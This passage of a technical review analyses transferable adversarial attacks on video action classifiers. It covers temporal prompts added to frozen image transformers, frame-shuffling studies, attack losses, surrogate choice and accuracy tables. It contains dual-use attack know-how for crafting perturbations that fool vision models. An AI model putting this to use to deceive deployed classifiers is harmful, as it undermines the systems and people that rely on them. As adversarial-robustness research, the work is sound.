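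Huang and colleagues call these figures upper bounds on the effect of motion, but the frame selector makes that doubtful. It tries several frames and keeps the most confident answer, an advantage the original clip did not get. A version that picked the frame using the true label beat the original clips by 11 points on Kinetics. Selection can therefore add accuracy that has nothing to do with correcting the test, so motion might contribute somewhat more than 5 or 6 points.

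The uncorrected drop also matters, at least to an attacker, because it shows that a classifier can be sensitive to unusual temporal input without relying on motion to tell actions apart. C3D needed little information from the actual motion in a UCF-101 clip, but its accuracy still fell 25 points when the clip stopped moving.

### Shuffling the frames

Shuffling a video destroys the order of its frames but keeps every frame. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, preferred it for that reason and tested it on people rather than networks so that the result would not depend on any one architecture. Fast shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and viewers still see motion in it, so the experimenters showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, like a slide show. Viewers chose the action from 5 to 15 related options.

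Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found that few classes needed frame order to be recognized. They counted 32 of these temporal classes among the 400 in Kinetics and 18 among the 174 in Something-Something, the smaller predecessor of SSv2. Ski jumping had the largest drop in Kinetics, 73 points, because shuffled clips of it look like other kinds of skiing. Shuffling also made sneezing hard to tell from yawning.

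The datasets differ more than the two counts, 8% and 10% of classes, suggest, because each had a different threshold. A Kinetics class generally qualified if human accuracy fell by more than 40 points, whereas a Something-Something class needed a fall of more than 60. Even so, people could identify many Something-Something actions from shuffled frames.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then gave each network a temporal score, its accuracy on the 50 temporal classes minus its accuracy on 50 static ones. I3D had the highest overall accuracy of the networks they compared, 51.5%, but a temporal score of only 3.6 points, against 5.2 for a plain 3D ResNet. They suspect that I3D's temporal score is low because the network is initialized with ImageNet filters. If they are right, I3D should be an unusually easy target for an attacker with an ImageNet surrogate, because both models build on ImageNet training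 and rely on appearance.

Shuffling a clip's frames is a milder test than freezing the clip on a single frame, and the two can give very different impressions of the same model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applied both tests to six video models on MVP, a physics benchmark that scores consistency over pairs of clips. With a readout that attends across time, the models scored between 84% and 95% on normal clips. Their scores fell by 14 to 49 points with shuffled frames and by 73 to 84 points with a single frame. Some of the single-frame drop must come from the missing frames rather than the loss of order.

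### Static and dynamic information inside the network

Accuracy tests can't show what a network's features contain. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured this directly. They call information static if a single frame supplies it and dynamic if it takes several frames. (Dynamic is broader than motion: a flashing lamp that stays in place is dynamic.)

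Their method compares features across pairs of clips. A static pair has the same frames in a different order. A dynamic pair has the same movement but different colours and textures, which a style-transfer program changes. For each pair type they correlate each channel's output across the two clips and average over channels. A high correlation for static pairs means that shuffling hardly affects the features. They then convert the correlations into shares of the layer:

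$$\text{share}_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}} .$$

$S_F$ is the correlation for factor $F$, and the last term stands for pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1.

This conversion narrows the range of the numbers, so a layer with a correlation of 1 for static pairs and 0 for dynamic pairs would get a static share of only 42%. The table therefore also lists the correlations, calculated back from the published shares. SlowOnly and FastOnly are the two halves of SlowFast, trained separately. Diving48 is a dataset of competitive dives.

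| Training data | Network | Static share (%) | Dynamic share (%) | Correlation after shuffling | Correlation after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | SlowOnly | 38.4 | 21.4 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Kinetics-400 | FastOnly | 30.9 | 27.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | SlowOnly | 34.0 | 23.1 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Diving48 | FastOnly | 27.3 | 23.8 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SSv2 | SlowOnly | 30.7 | 28.2 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
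| SSv2 | FastOnly | 21.9 | 31.6 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Shuffling the frames barely changes SlowOnly's final features after training on Kinetics-400. After training on SSv2 it changes them much more, and in FastOnly it changes them almost completely. So the training data matters about as much as the architecture. When Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, accuracy also fell by a larger percentage on SSv2 than on Kinetics-400 or Diving48.

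Comparing static and dynamic within a row is less reliable because the result depends on how drastic the two alterations are. Repainting a clip in another style may be a bigger change than reordering eight frames. Comparisons down a column avoid most of this problem.

Among networks trained on Kinetics-400, Kowal and colleagues found a heavy static bias in every single-stream model except FastOnly. These models include I3D and TimeSformer, the main target of Naseer and colleagues. I3D had about as many dynamic channels as a network that processes frames one at a time, which suggests that its 3D filters mostly act like 2D filters. The fast pathway of SlowFast had considerably more dynamic channels.

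The success of I2V is less puzzling given that Wei and colleagues tested it only on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, where a classifier can get most answers right from appearance. Their results provide little evidence about target models that need motion.

### Current video models

Video models have improved a great deal since these studies, so the findings might no longer hold. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a video model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip, and compared it with other large encoders. Each encoder stayed frozen while a small transformer learned to classify its output. The table shows accuracy in percent.

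| Encoder | Type | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | image | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP2 | image | 87.3 | 49.9 |
| Perception Encoder | image | 88.5 | 55.4 |
| InternVideo2 | video | 89.4 | 69.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-g) | video | 86.6 | 75.3 |

The best image encoder scores within a point of the best video encoder on Kinetics-400 but 20 points behind it on SSv2. *V-JEPA 2* accordingly classes Kinetics-400 as a test of appearance, even though the dataset's labels name actions.

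The encoders learned from different data, which could explain part of the gap on SSv2. *LeVJEPA* (2026) removes this difference by training DINOv2 on single frames from the same videos as its own video model, with the same amount of computation. The image model scored higher than the video model on ImageNet (53.8% to 50.7%) but much lower on SSv2 (16.9% to 30.4%). This is good evidence that learning from separate frames itself reduces accuracy on motion.

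Still, an accuracy of 50% on SSv2 is well above chance, since there are 174 classes. In the *V-JEPA 2* comparison, the small transformer received the image features of all frames together and could compare them. The image encoder computed nothing about motion, but its features contained enough information about where things were in each frame for the trained transformer to infer some of the motion. An attacker can also train a module on top of a frozen image encoder, and the combined system does not necessarily lack motion information as the encoder does.

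Models that do well on SSv2 differ in how they use time. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) played SSv2 clips backwards and measured how coherently predictions flipped to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism. A target model can therefore be highly accurate on a motion dataset and still be fairly insensitive to the direction of time.

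The same study suggests that cosine similarity, which I2V uses to measure damage, can be a poor guide to lost accuracy. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out large parts of the clips, VideoPrism's features kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the clean ones, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%, while V-JEPA 2.1 kept 46.1%. The information that decides the class may occupy a small part of the feature vector, so turning the vector as far as possible may not be the best way to destroy that information.

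Video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words, seem to depend even less on frame order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. That figure understates how much the models depend on order, because they would get some answers right by guessing. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a model that falls from 60% to 49% keeps 82% of its accuracy but loses almost a third of its margin above chance.

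*Moment-Video* (2026) tests models with questions about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered three models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Removing the frames that showed the event lowered their scores by 7.7 to 15 points, on a smaller set of questions. Seeing the right frame seems to matter more than seeing the frames in order.

Training can make models rely more on frame order. *ORDO* (2026) trained video-language models on examples whose answers depend on order. Shuffling or reversing the test frames lowered the original models' scores on a temporal benchmark by about 9 points and the retrained models' scores by 24 to 30. Keeping neighbouring pairs of frames intact during the shuffle recovered only about 1.5 points. Most of the useful order therefore lies in longer stretches of the clip, which is a problem for any attack that focuses on differences between consecutive frames.

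### A prediction to test

If missing motion is what limits transfer from image models, then giving the attacker temporal information should help most where the target depends on it. Both quantities are measurable. The target's dependence on order is the share of its accuracy that shuffling removes,

$$D = \frac{A_{\text{ordered}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{A_{\text{ordered}}},$$

and the gain from a temporal remedy is

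$$G = \frac{A_{\text{frame}} - A_{\text{temporal}}}{A_{\text{ordered}}},$$

where $A_{\text{frame}}$ is the target's accuracy under a frame-by-frame attack and $A_{\text{temporal}}$ its accuracy under the same attack with the remedy added. The prediction is that $G$ rises with $D$, and so should be larger on SSv2 than on Kinetics-400. It should apply to temporal prompts and to losses that compare neighbouring frames.

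Naseer and colleagues' results for FGSM on an unmodified DeiT-B are mixed on whether frame-by-frame attacks are weaker on SSv2. TimeSformer lost 24% of its correct answers on Kinetics-400 and 50% on SSv2, the opposite of what missing motion would suggest. The 3D ResNet lost 63% on Kinetics-400 and 42% on SSv2. Other factors probably matter too, such as a model's margin on the clips it classifies correctly. SSv2 has many similar classes and low clean accuracy, so a small perturbation may be enough to change an answer.

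Narrow margins could inflate $G$ on SSv2 as well, since any stronger attack might gain more on a fragile target. One control would be to run a better image attack with no temporal component, such as OPS, on the same targets. If its gain over the old attack were also larger on SSv2, something other than motion would have to explain the extra gain from a temporal remedy.

A comparison across clips within one dataset, using one target, would be cleaner. The target still classifies some clips correctly when their frames are shuffled, but misclassifies others. A remedy that works through motion should help mainly on the clips that the target misclassifies after shuffling. It should also lose its advantage when the attacker trains the temporal component on shuffled clips. If the advantage remains, it more likely comes from the labels, the adaptation to the target's dataset or the extra computation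 that came with the remedy.

A small $D$ does not quite rule out a large $G$. Shuffling gives the target random false motion, but an attacker can search for the most harmful false motion, so a classifier that withstands shuffling may still fail under attack. The attacker would then need to find a weakness in how the target processes time, and a gain on Kinetics-400 alone would not show that the attacker had found one.

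## How temporal prompts are added to a frozen image model

Naseer and colleagues keep an image model's weights fixed and train a small network in front of it to give it access to a whole clip. The small network turns each frame into a single vector, called a temporal prompt, and the image model receives these vectors along with the patches of one frame.

### Prompt tuning

A prompt was originally an instruction placed before a language model's input text. Researchers later replaced the words with vectors trained by gradient descent. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, did the same for vision transformers. They inserted a few extra vectors next to the class token and the patches, and trained only these vectors and a new final layer on each new task. Self-attention mixes the prompts into the class token just as it mixes in the patches.

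The shallow version adds prompts only at the first layer. Fifty prompts of 768 numbers each add 38,400 parameters, or 0.04% of a base-sized model. The deep version adds new prompts at every layer, for a total of 0.46 million parameters. On 24 image-recognition tasks, the deep version beat full fine-tuning (updating every weight) on 20, and the shallow version beat it on 9. Naseer and colleagues started from the shallow version.

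After training, the prompts of Jia and colleagues are the same for every input, so they cannot carry information about a particular clip. Temporal prompts have to differ from clip to clip, so a small network computes them from the input. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call these generated prompts in their survey, *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*.

### From eight frames to one pass

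For a clip of eight frames the computation runs as follows:

1. Turn the eight frames into patch vectors, 196 per frame and 1,568 in all.
2. Pass all of them through one trainable self-attention block.
3. Pool the block's outputs within each frame, which leaves eight temporal prompts.
4. Pick one frame at random and keep its 196 original patch vectors.
5. Feed the prompts, these patches and two class tokens into the frozen transformer.
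6. Average the outputs for the prompts and the temporal class token, and let a new final layer, the temporal head, score the actions.

Write $h$ for the trainable block, $z^i$ for the patches of the chosen frame $i$, and $c_v$ and $c_s$ for the temporal and image class tokens. The frozen transformer $F$ then computes

$$F\big(\big[\,c_v,\ h(x),\ c_s,\ z^i\,\big]\big),$$

with 1 + 8 + 1 + 196 = 206 input vectors.

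Training updates the block, the temporal class token and the temporal head. The image model stays fixed, including its own class token. Naseer and colleagues trained for 15 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, using 16 A100 GPUs for large datasets such as Kinetics-400 and two for small ones. An attacker would have to pay for labelled videos and computing time even if the image model is free.

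With DeiT-B as the image model, the design has 7.7 million trained parameters, about 200 times as many as fifty shallow prompts would have. A single block of a base-sized vision transformer has about 7.1 million, so nearly all the trained parameters must be in the block that processes the frames. The term "prompt" understates what the attacker trains, which is a small video network whose output passes through a frozen image model.

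Adding temporal prompts barely changed DeiT-B's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 81.8% before adaptation and between 81.7% and 81.9% after adaptation to each of the four video datasets. Accuracy could have changed even with frozen weights, because the image class token can use information from the temporal prompts in every layer. Removing the prompts restores the original model exactly.

### What the design saves

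Naseer and colleagues decided against feeding all 1,568 patches into the frozen transformer because self-attention would take too much computation. The table gives the number of attention pairs in one layer and the total computation for one clip in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). They reported all the figures except the one for all patches, which is an estimate based on the standard dimensions of a base-sized model.

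| Method | Vectors per pass | Passes | Attention pairs per layer | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches together | 1,568 | 1 | 2,458,624 | about 179 |
| TimeSformer | 1,568 | 1 | about 320,000 | 196 |
| DeiT-B, frame by frame | 197 | 8 | 310,472 | 140.6 |
| DeiT-B with temporal prompts | 206 | 1 | 42,436 | 34.1 |

Temporal prompts need about 58 times fewer attention pairs per layer than keeping all the patches, but only about five times less computation. A transformer of this size does most of its computation on each vector separately, so that part grows with the number of vectors rather than the number of pairs.

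The trainable block still compares all 1,568 patches with each other, but only once. By the same estimate, the block uses about 14.9 GFLOPs, the frozen transformer 18.3, and the conversion of patches into vectors 0.9. These add up to the reported 34.1 GFLOPs. If the block compared patches only within each frame, the total would be about 31, so the reported figure is evidence that the block relates frames to one another.

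Training the block saves less than its parameter count suggests, because gradients must still be backpropagated through the whole frozen transformer to reach it. Xiao and colleagues point out that prompt tuning saves the memory for weight gradients and optimiser states but still has to store the intermediate results of every layer. This matters little to an attacker, who has to backpropagate through the same transformer anyway to compute gradients for the pixels.

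### Does the order of the frames count?

Self-attention treats its inputs as an unordered set unless each vector includes an encoding of its position. Vision transformers add an encoding for each patch's position in the image. The paper by Naseer and colleagues doesn't describe one for each frame's position in the clip, although their source code builds on TimeSformer's and may include one.

Without such a code, shuffling the frames only changes the order of the prompts. The frozen transformer then returns the same class token for any prompt order, as Jia and colleagues note for their own design, and the final average removes any remaining information about frame order. If the same frame were randomly chosen for both, a clip and its reversal would get exactly the same scores.

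The block could still respond to change. If a cup is on the table in one frame and in the air in another, comparing the frames can detect that its position differs. The block could not distinguish picking the cup up from putting it down. This information is dynamic in Kowal and colleagues' terms, but it does not include the order of the frames.

### The attack objective

Once the prompts are trained, the attacker maximises

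$$L = L_s - L_{ss}, \qquad L_s = -\log p_y(x'), \qquad L_{ss} = \cos\big(\tilde c_s(x'),\ \tilde c_s(x)\big).$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the temporal head assigns to the correct action, and $\tilde c_s$ is the image class token output by the frozen transformer. Raising $L_s$ makes the adapted model worse at recognizing the action. Lowering $L_{ss}$ turns the image class token of the perturbed clip away from that of the clean clip, much as I2V does with the intermediate features of each frame. The sum replaces $J$ in FGSM, PGD, MIM or DIM.

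The classification loss and the cosine term have equal weight, but the classification loss can grow without limit while a cosine can fall by at most 2, so the classification loss may dominate the later steps. As in I2V, the cosine term has no gradient at the clean clip, so it does not affect FGSM's single step.

Without temporal prompts, Naseer and colleagues used only the cosine term, which has zero gradient at the original frames. In exact arithmetic, FGSM would therefore leave the frames unchanged. On a computer, rounding errors would produce tiny gradients, which the sign function would turn into full-size steps. Naseer and colleagues do not mention starting FGSM from a different point, so their FGSM baseline may be closer to noise than to a real attack, which would exaggerate the gain from temporal prompts. The iterated attacks are safer to compare because the cosine term has a gradient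 once the frames have changed.

One reason Naseer and colleagues give for keeping the image model frozen is that fine-tuning overwrites the image features that the cosine term exploits. When they fine-tuned all of DINO together with the prompts, it recognised actions better but was a worse surrogate. TimeSformer's accuracy on UCF-101 was 56.3% under the fine-tuned model's perturbations, against 45.2% under the frozen model's. They did not check their explanation directly by testing the attack without the cosine term, and for DeiT-B on HMDB-51 fine-tuning made almost no difference.

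### How the gradients reach the pixels

A change to a pixel can affect the loss through the temporal prompts or through the patches of the chosen frame. With $p^s$ for the prompt of frame $s$, the gradient for frame $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^t} = \sum_{s=1}^{8} \left(\frac{\partial p^s}{\partial x^t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial p^s} \;+\; \mathbf{1}[t = i]\left(\frac{\partial z^i}{\partial x^i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^i} .$$

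The sum depends on every frame through the prompts. Changing frame 4 also changes the prompt for frame 5, because the trainable block compares patches across frames. The gradient for one frame therefore depends on the others, and the mixed derivatives, which are zero in a frame-by-frame attack, are generally nonzero here.

The last term runs through the patches and reaches only the chosen frame. The classification loss and the cosine use both routes because all 206 vectors interact in the frozen transformer.

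At each step, seven of the eight frames get their gradient only through the prompts, where each frame's 150,528 pixel values are reduced to 768 numbers. These frames still change as much as the chosen one because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. Naseer and colleagues do not say whether they draw a new frame at every step. If they keep the same frame, the other seven never receive a direct gradient. If they redraw it, each frame would be picked 2.5 times on average over twenty steps, with a 7% chance of never being picked.

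A frame-by-frame attack sends the image model's direct gradient to every frame at every step. Temporal prompts link the frames but remove most of that direct gradient. Running the attack once without the direct gradient and once without the link between frames would show how much each contributes to transfer.

### The same method without any motion

Naseer and colleagues also applied the method to still images, using changes in resolution in place of changes over time. They trained the block and prompts on ImageNet images at 56, 96, 120 and 224 pixels a side. This made the frozen models much better at classifying small images. For example, DeiT-T's accuracy at 96 pixels rose from 7.7% to 45%. The attack uses the models adapted to all these resolutions as an ensemble and computes the perturbation at 224 pixels.

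They tested it with DIM on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and eight unseen image models, and compared it with their earlier attack, which builds an ensemble from a single DeiT-B. The table gives the average share of pictures whose label changed, calculated from their results.

| Surrogate | Four convolutional targets | Four transformer targets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, earlier attack | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
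| DeiT-B, several resolutions | 90.9 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| DINO, several resolutions | 92.4 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| CLIP, several resolutions | 64.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 |

With DeiT-B, the new attack beat the earlier one on every target. The attack was far weaker with CLIP. Naseer and colleagues found letter-like patterns in the CLIP perturbations and attribute them to the model's training on captions.

The gain with DeiT-B on photographs cannot come from motion, so prompts of this design can evidently improve transfer in other ways, and may do so on video too. Training at several resolutions resembles the random resizing in DIM, and averaging several models usually improves transfer as well. Testing an ensemble of four copies all trained at 224 pixels would show whether varying the resolution adds anything.

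On video, using several resolutions added little to the attack. Against TimeSformer, an ensemble of DeiT-B adapted at three resolutions lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points on UCF-101 and 0.8 on HMDB-51, about the size of the sampling error. The ensemble's 56-pixel model was also a poor classifier, labeling 32.3% of UCF-101 clips correctly.

### Other ways to adapt image models to video

The design takes little compute, but the model learns little of what SSv2 requires. *AIM* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), from the same year, does far better with frozen image weights. It inserts adapters, which are small trainable layers, into every block of the frozen transformer. It also uses each block's frozen attention layer a second time, to relate patches at the same position in different frames. The table shows accuracy on SSv2 in percent.

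| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, frames averaged | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| Adapters within frames only | 3.7 | 36.7 |
| Attention and adapters across frames added | 10.8 | 61.2 |
| Complete AIM | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| TimeSformer, fully fine-tuned | 121 | 59.5 |
| Temporal prompts on DeiT-B | 7.7 | 17.5 |

The last row comes from Naseer and colleagues and the rest from Yang and colleagues, who pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and tested three views of each clip instead of one. TimeSformer scored 59.5% in Yang's tests and 45.1% in Naseer's, so the different conditions probably account for some of the difference, but they are unlikely to account for 44 points. Temporal prompts do only slightly better than averaging the frames of a frozen model, and much worse than adapters that have no access to motion.

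A likely reason is that the design pools each frame into a single vector after only one block, which loses much of the position information needed to detect motion. AIM keeps the patches separate and in place, so they can be compared across frames in all twelve blocks.

Later prompt methods for frozen models have the same weakness. *STOP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each pair of neighbouring frames differs and inserts more prompts where the change is larger. It also adds prompts to the patches that change most. With CLIP, it reached 21.4% on SSv2, while the other prompt methods in the comparison scored between 15.6% and 18.3%. A fully fine-tuned CLIP reached 69.4%.

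In *Is Temporal Prompting All We Need For Limited Labeled Action Recognition?*, Gowda, Gao and colleagues (2025) pass every frame through CLIP and then slide a filter along the sequence of outputs. The filter has a separate weight for each time offset, so its result depends on the order of the frames. They join this result to each frame's features and also train adapters inside CLIP.

Work from 2026 tends to exchange information between frames inside the image model. In *Intrinsic Temporal Adaptation of CLIP for Partially Relevant Video Retrieval* (2026), the last few layers attend over groups of neighbouring frames, such as two or four, and a learned term marks the frames' relative positions in time. *MATA* (2026) adds a purely temporal adapter to a frozen CLIP to recognise brief movements in gymnastics and diving. *PKS^4* (2026) uses a single temporal module at an intermediate layer, because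 adapters spread over many layers still take a lot of memory to train.

An attacker could use these models as surrogates too. AIM would be a clearer test of whether motion information helps, since it keeps the image weights and classifies most SSv2 actions correctly. All eight frames also pass through its transformer, so each would receive a direct gradient at every step. The attack would need more computation than a frame-by-frame one, and the attacker would have to switch the adapters off to compute the cosine term on the original image features.

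## What temporal prompts achieve, and whether motion explains it

Adding temporal prompts to the attack lowered the target's accuracy further in all 160 video comparisons that Naseer and colleagues published, though in one case by only a tenth of a point. They attacked TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet on four datasets, using five image models as surrogates and four update rules (FGSM, PGD, MIM and DIM).

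The budget was 16, each clip had eight frames, and the iterated attacks took twenty steps. The table gives accuracy in percent under DIM, which was usually the strongest of the four attacks on TimeSformer once the prompts were added. Each cell lists accuracy without prompts, then with them.

| Surrogate | TimeSformer, UCF-101 | TimeSformer, HMDB-51 | TimeSformer, Kinetics-400 | TimeSformer, SSv2 | 3D ResNet, Kinetics-400 |
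|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean clips) | 90.6 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| DeiT-T | 75.3 → 62.6 | 28.2 → 16.9 | 59.2 → 48.1 | 24.3 → 20.5 | 29.5 → 24.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.3 → 54.1 | 29.4 → 12.3 | 57.5 → 42.8 | 24.1 → 17.7 | 29.8 → 22.3 |
| DeiT-B | 75.9 → 55.5 | 28.8 → 12.6 | 57.8 → 40.6 | 24.5 → 16.8 | 30.5 → 21.5 |
| DINO | 64.9 → 45.2 | 23.1 → 7.3 | 51.8 → 35.8 | 22.6 → 15.8 | 27.6 → 18.3 |
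| CLIP | 78.0 → 73.4 | 29.5 → 22.7 | 61.0 → 56.7 | 26.9 → 25.1 | 32.8 → 31.5 |

Naseer and colleagues write in their abstract that an attack from DeiT-B with temporal prompts reduces a video model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 by 35%. This is a drop of 35 percentage points, from 75.6% to 40.6%. DeiT-B without prompts already lowers accuracy by 17.8 points, so the prompts add 17.2, or about half of the total drop.

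Temporal prompts add less to attacks on the 3D ResNet. On Kinetics-400, attacks from DeiT-B without prompts cut the ResNet's accuracy from 60.5% to 30.5%, and adding prompts lowers it by another 9 points. On UCF-101, attacks without prompts lower accuracy by 38.4 points, and prompts lower it by another 4.2. Naseer and colleagues conclude that TimeSformer's separate attention over time and space is more robust than 3D convolution.

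The 3D ResNet may be vulnerable to any strong added texture. A one-step FGSM attack made on DeiT-B without prompts lowers its accuracy on UCF-101 from 79.9% to 25.0%, while twenty steps of PGD lower it only to 69.9%. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, and PGD often ends with smaller changes. If the size of the change matters more than its direction, random noise might do similar damage, but there is no random-noise control to test this. TimeSformer is therefore the better target for judging what the prompts add.

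The unprompted FGSM results on TimeSformer look only partly like noise. Attacks from the three sizes of DeiT leave almost the same accuracy on UCF-101 (74.7% to 75.5%), as one would expect if the sign step mostly magnified rounding errors. But attacks from DINO leave 71.0% and those from CLIP leave 79.8%, a gap too wide for noise alone.

The size of the image model matters only with prompts. On Kinetics-400, TimeSformer's accuracy under attack varies by at most 1.7 points across the three DeiT models without prompts. With prompts, it falls from 48.1% for the smallest model to 40.6% for the largest. The larger models also recognise actions better after adaptation (44.6%, 53.0% and 57.0% on Kinetics-400, from smallest to largest), so perhaps a better action classifier makes a better surrogate.

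### Why CLIP is the weakest surrogate

CLIP's results contradict that idea. With temporal prompts, it classifies 67.3% of Kinetics-400 clips correctly, 10 points more than DINO or DeiT-B, but its perturbations transfer worst. Without prompts, the difference in transfer is small: TimeSformer's accuracy is 61.0% under attack from CLIP and 57.8% under attack from DeiT-B. With prompts, the gap grows to 16 points because they improve CLIP's attack by only 4.3 points.

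Naseer and colleagues attribute the problem to CLIP's training on captions. The letter-like patterns in its perturbations may be an efficient way to fool a model that has learned to connect pictures with words, but they are less likely to work on a model trained without text. Naseer and colleagues expect the temporal prompts to acquire the same bias, because the prompts interact with CLIP's frozen features in every layer.

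To measure the bias, they compared the features of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, with CLIP's text features for "a photo of a" followed by its class name. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 for CLIP's image features, 0.005 for DeiT-B's and 0.002 for DINO's.

These numbers are weak evidence about transfer. CLIP's training pulls its image and text features together, so a clearly positive cosine is expected. DeiT-B and DINO learned their features separately from CLIP's text network, so the same position in an image vector and a text vector need not represent the same thing. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. DeiT-B could represent the same information as CLIP's text network and still score near zero.

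The letter patterns are better evidence, but CLIP's weak transfer could also be explained by its training pictures, which are different and far more numerous. Training the same network on those pictures without their captions would separate the two explanations. An easier test would be to attack a video classifier that was trained with captions. If text bias is the problem, attacks made with CLIP should transfer to that classifier about as well as attacks made with DINO.

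Under DIM, DINO is the strongest surrogate against TimeSformer on all four datasets, with or without prompts. Against the 3D ResNet, it is the strongest on all four only with prompts. Without them, DeiT-B is stronger on UCF-101, reducing accuracy to 41.5% compared with 43.5% for DINO. Since DINO and DeiT-B share a design and were trained on the same images, the difference between them probably comes from DINO's training without labels.

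### What labels and training data contribute

The attacks with and without prompts differ in more than temporal information. The unprompted attack uses only the cosine term, while the prompted one also uses the clip's true label and runs on a model that learned the actions from the target's training set. Naseer and colleagues state both conditions but credit the gain to dynamic cues.

One pass through the prompted model takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as a frame-by-frame pass, so extra computation during the attack does not explain the gain.

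*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) objects to this kind of access in transfer attacks generally. It points out that attackers in action-recognition experiments often know the target's dataset and list of labels and can train a surrogate with similar properties. Privacy rules may make that impossible in practice. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang) adds that existing attacks depend heavily on the surrogate and the target having similar decision boundaries. Training both models on the same clips and labels is an obvious way to make the boundaries similar. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time series, recommends training the surrogate on the target's training set for this reason.

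A label could help an attack even without motion. Suppose a network describes a clip of archery with two features, 4 for a grassy background and 3 for a bow, and the target recognises archery by the bow. The attacker can move the feature vector by a distance of 2. Turning the vector as far as possible from (4, 3) gives either about (4.5, 1.1) or about (2.3, 4.0). Both have a cosine of 0.92 with the clean vector, so an attack that only minimises the cosine could produce either. The first greatly weakens the bow feature, while the second strengthens it. Using a classification loss computed with the label "archery" would lead the attack to the first.

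Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and most changes of direction in such a space probably have little to do with the action. A label should therefore help more than it does in the example.

Naseer and colleagues removed these advantages in one experiment, a cross-task test in which the attacker trains the prompts on Kinetics-400 or SSv2 and attacks targets trained on UCF-101 or HMDB-51. The attack does not need the clip's label either, because it uses only a cosine loss. They compared the results only with attacks from video models, but a comparison with unprompted DINO from their main experiment is more informative. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent under DIM, with DINO as the surrogate throughout.

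| Target | No prompts, no labels | Prompts from Kinetics-400, no labels | Prompts from SSv2, no labels | Prompts with labels and the target's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 45.2 |
| TimeSformer, HMDB-51 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| 3D ResNet, UCF-101 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 42.6 | 32.2 |
| 3D ResNet, HMDB-51 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 10.6 |

Without labels or the target's data, the prompts improve the attack by 0.2 to 2.0 points. With both, they improve it by 6.1 to 19.7 points. Across the four targets, the gain without labels or data is only about 9% of the gain with them. Sampling error on 1,500 clips is about 1.2 points for a single result near 64%, so most of the smaller gains could be chance. But all eight favour the prompts, so a small real benefit is plausible.

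The two experiments probably use the same settings. Both use DIM and the same DINO model, and their targets have identical clean accuracies. In a nearby comparison in the same appendix, the results for prompted DINO exactly match those of the main experiment. But the description of the cross-task test doesn't restate the budget or the number of steps, so this is not certain.

The comparison has two other limits. The cross-task attack does not use the label, the target's data or the target's list of classes, so the comparison cannot show which omission mattered. The attack may also have left the temporal part of the model out of its objective. Naseer and colleagues define their cosine loss on the image class token, which the temporal prompts affect only indirectly, but they also describe this test as an attack on image and video representations together. If the loss used only the image token,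 the attack never directly targeted what the prompts had learned.

The near-tie could also mean that links between frames helped about as much as losing direct gradients to seven of the eight frames hurt.

Even with these reservations, labels and data seem to explain more of the gain than motion does. If motion were the main reason, prompts trained on 240,000 Kinetics clips should have improved results at least somewhat on UCF-101, which has many similar actions. Prompts trained on SSv2, whose labels depend more on movement, did no better overall than those trained on Kinetics-400.

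### Frame order and the motion dataset

Naseer and colleagues also tested their prompted models on shuffled frames. DeiT-B's accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 81.4% to 80.3%. Across three image models and four datasets, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average and by at most 1.7 (DINO on Kinetics-400). It rose in three of the twelve cases. On SSv2, where order should matter most, DeiT-B lost 0.6 points, DINO 0.3 and CLIP 0.8.

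They describe this as robustness to temporal variation. That may be an advantage in a classifier, but an attacker wants a surrogate whose gradients depend on frame order, which these models hardly use. The results fit a prompt-generating block that has no encoding of a frame's position in the clip, but they also fit a model that has one and learned to ignore it. Differences of about a point could easily come from drawing new frames for each test.

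An attack on a model that completely ignores frame order cannot be optimized to make a movement appear to run backwards, but the content of each frame can still affect how the attack perturbs the others.

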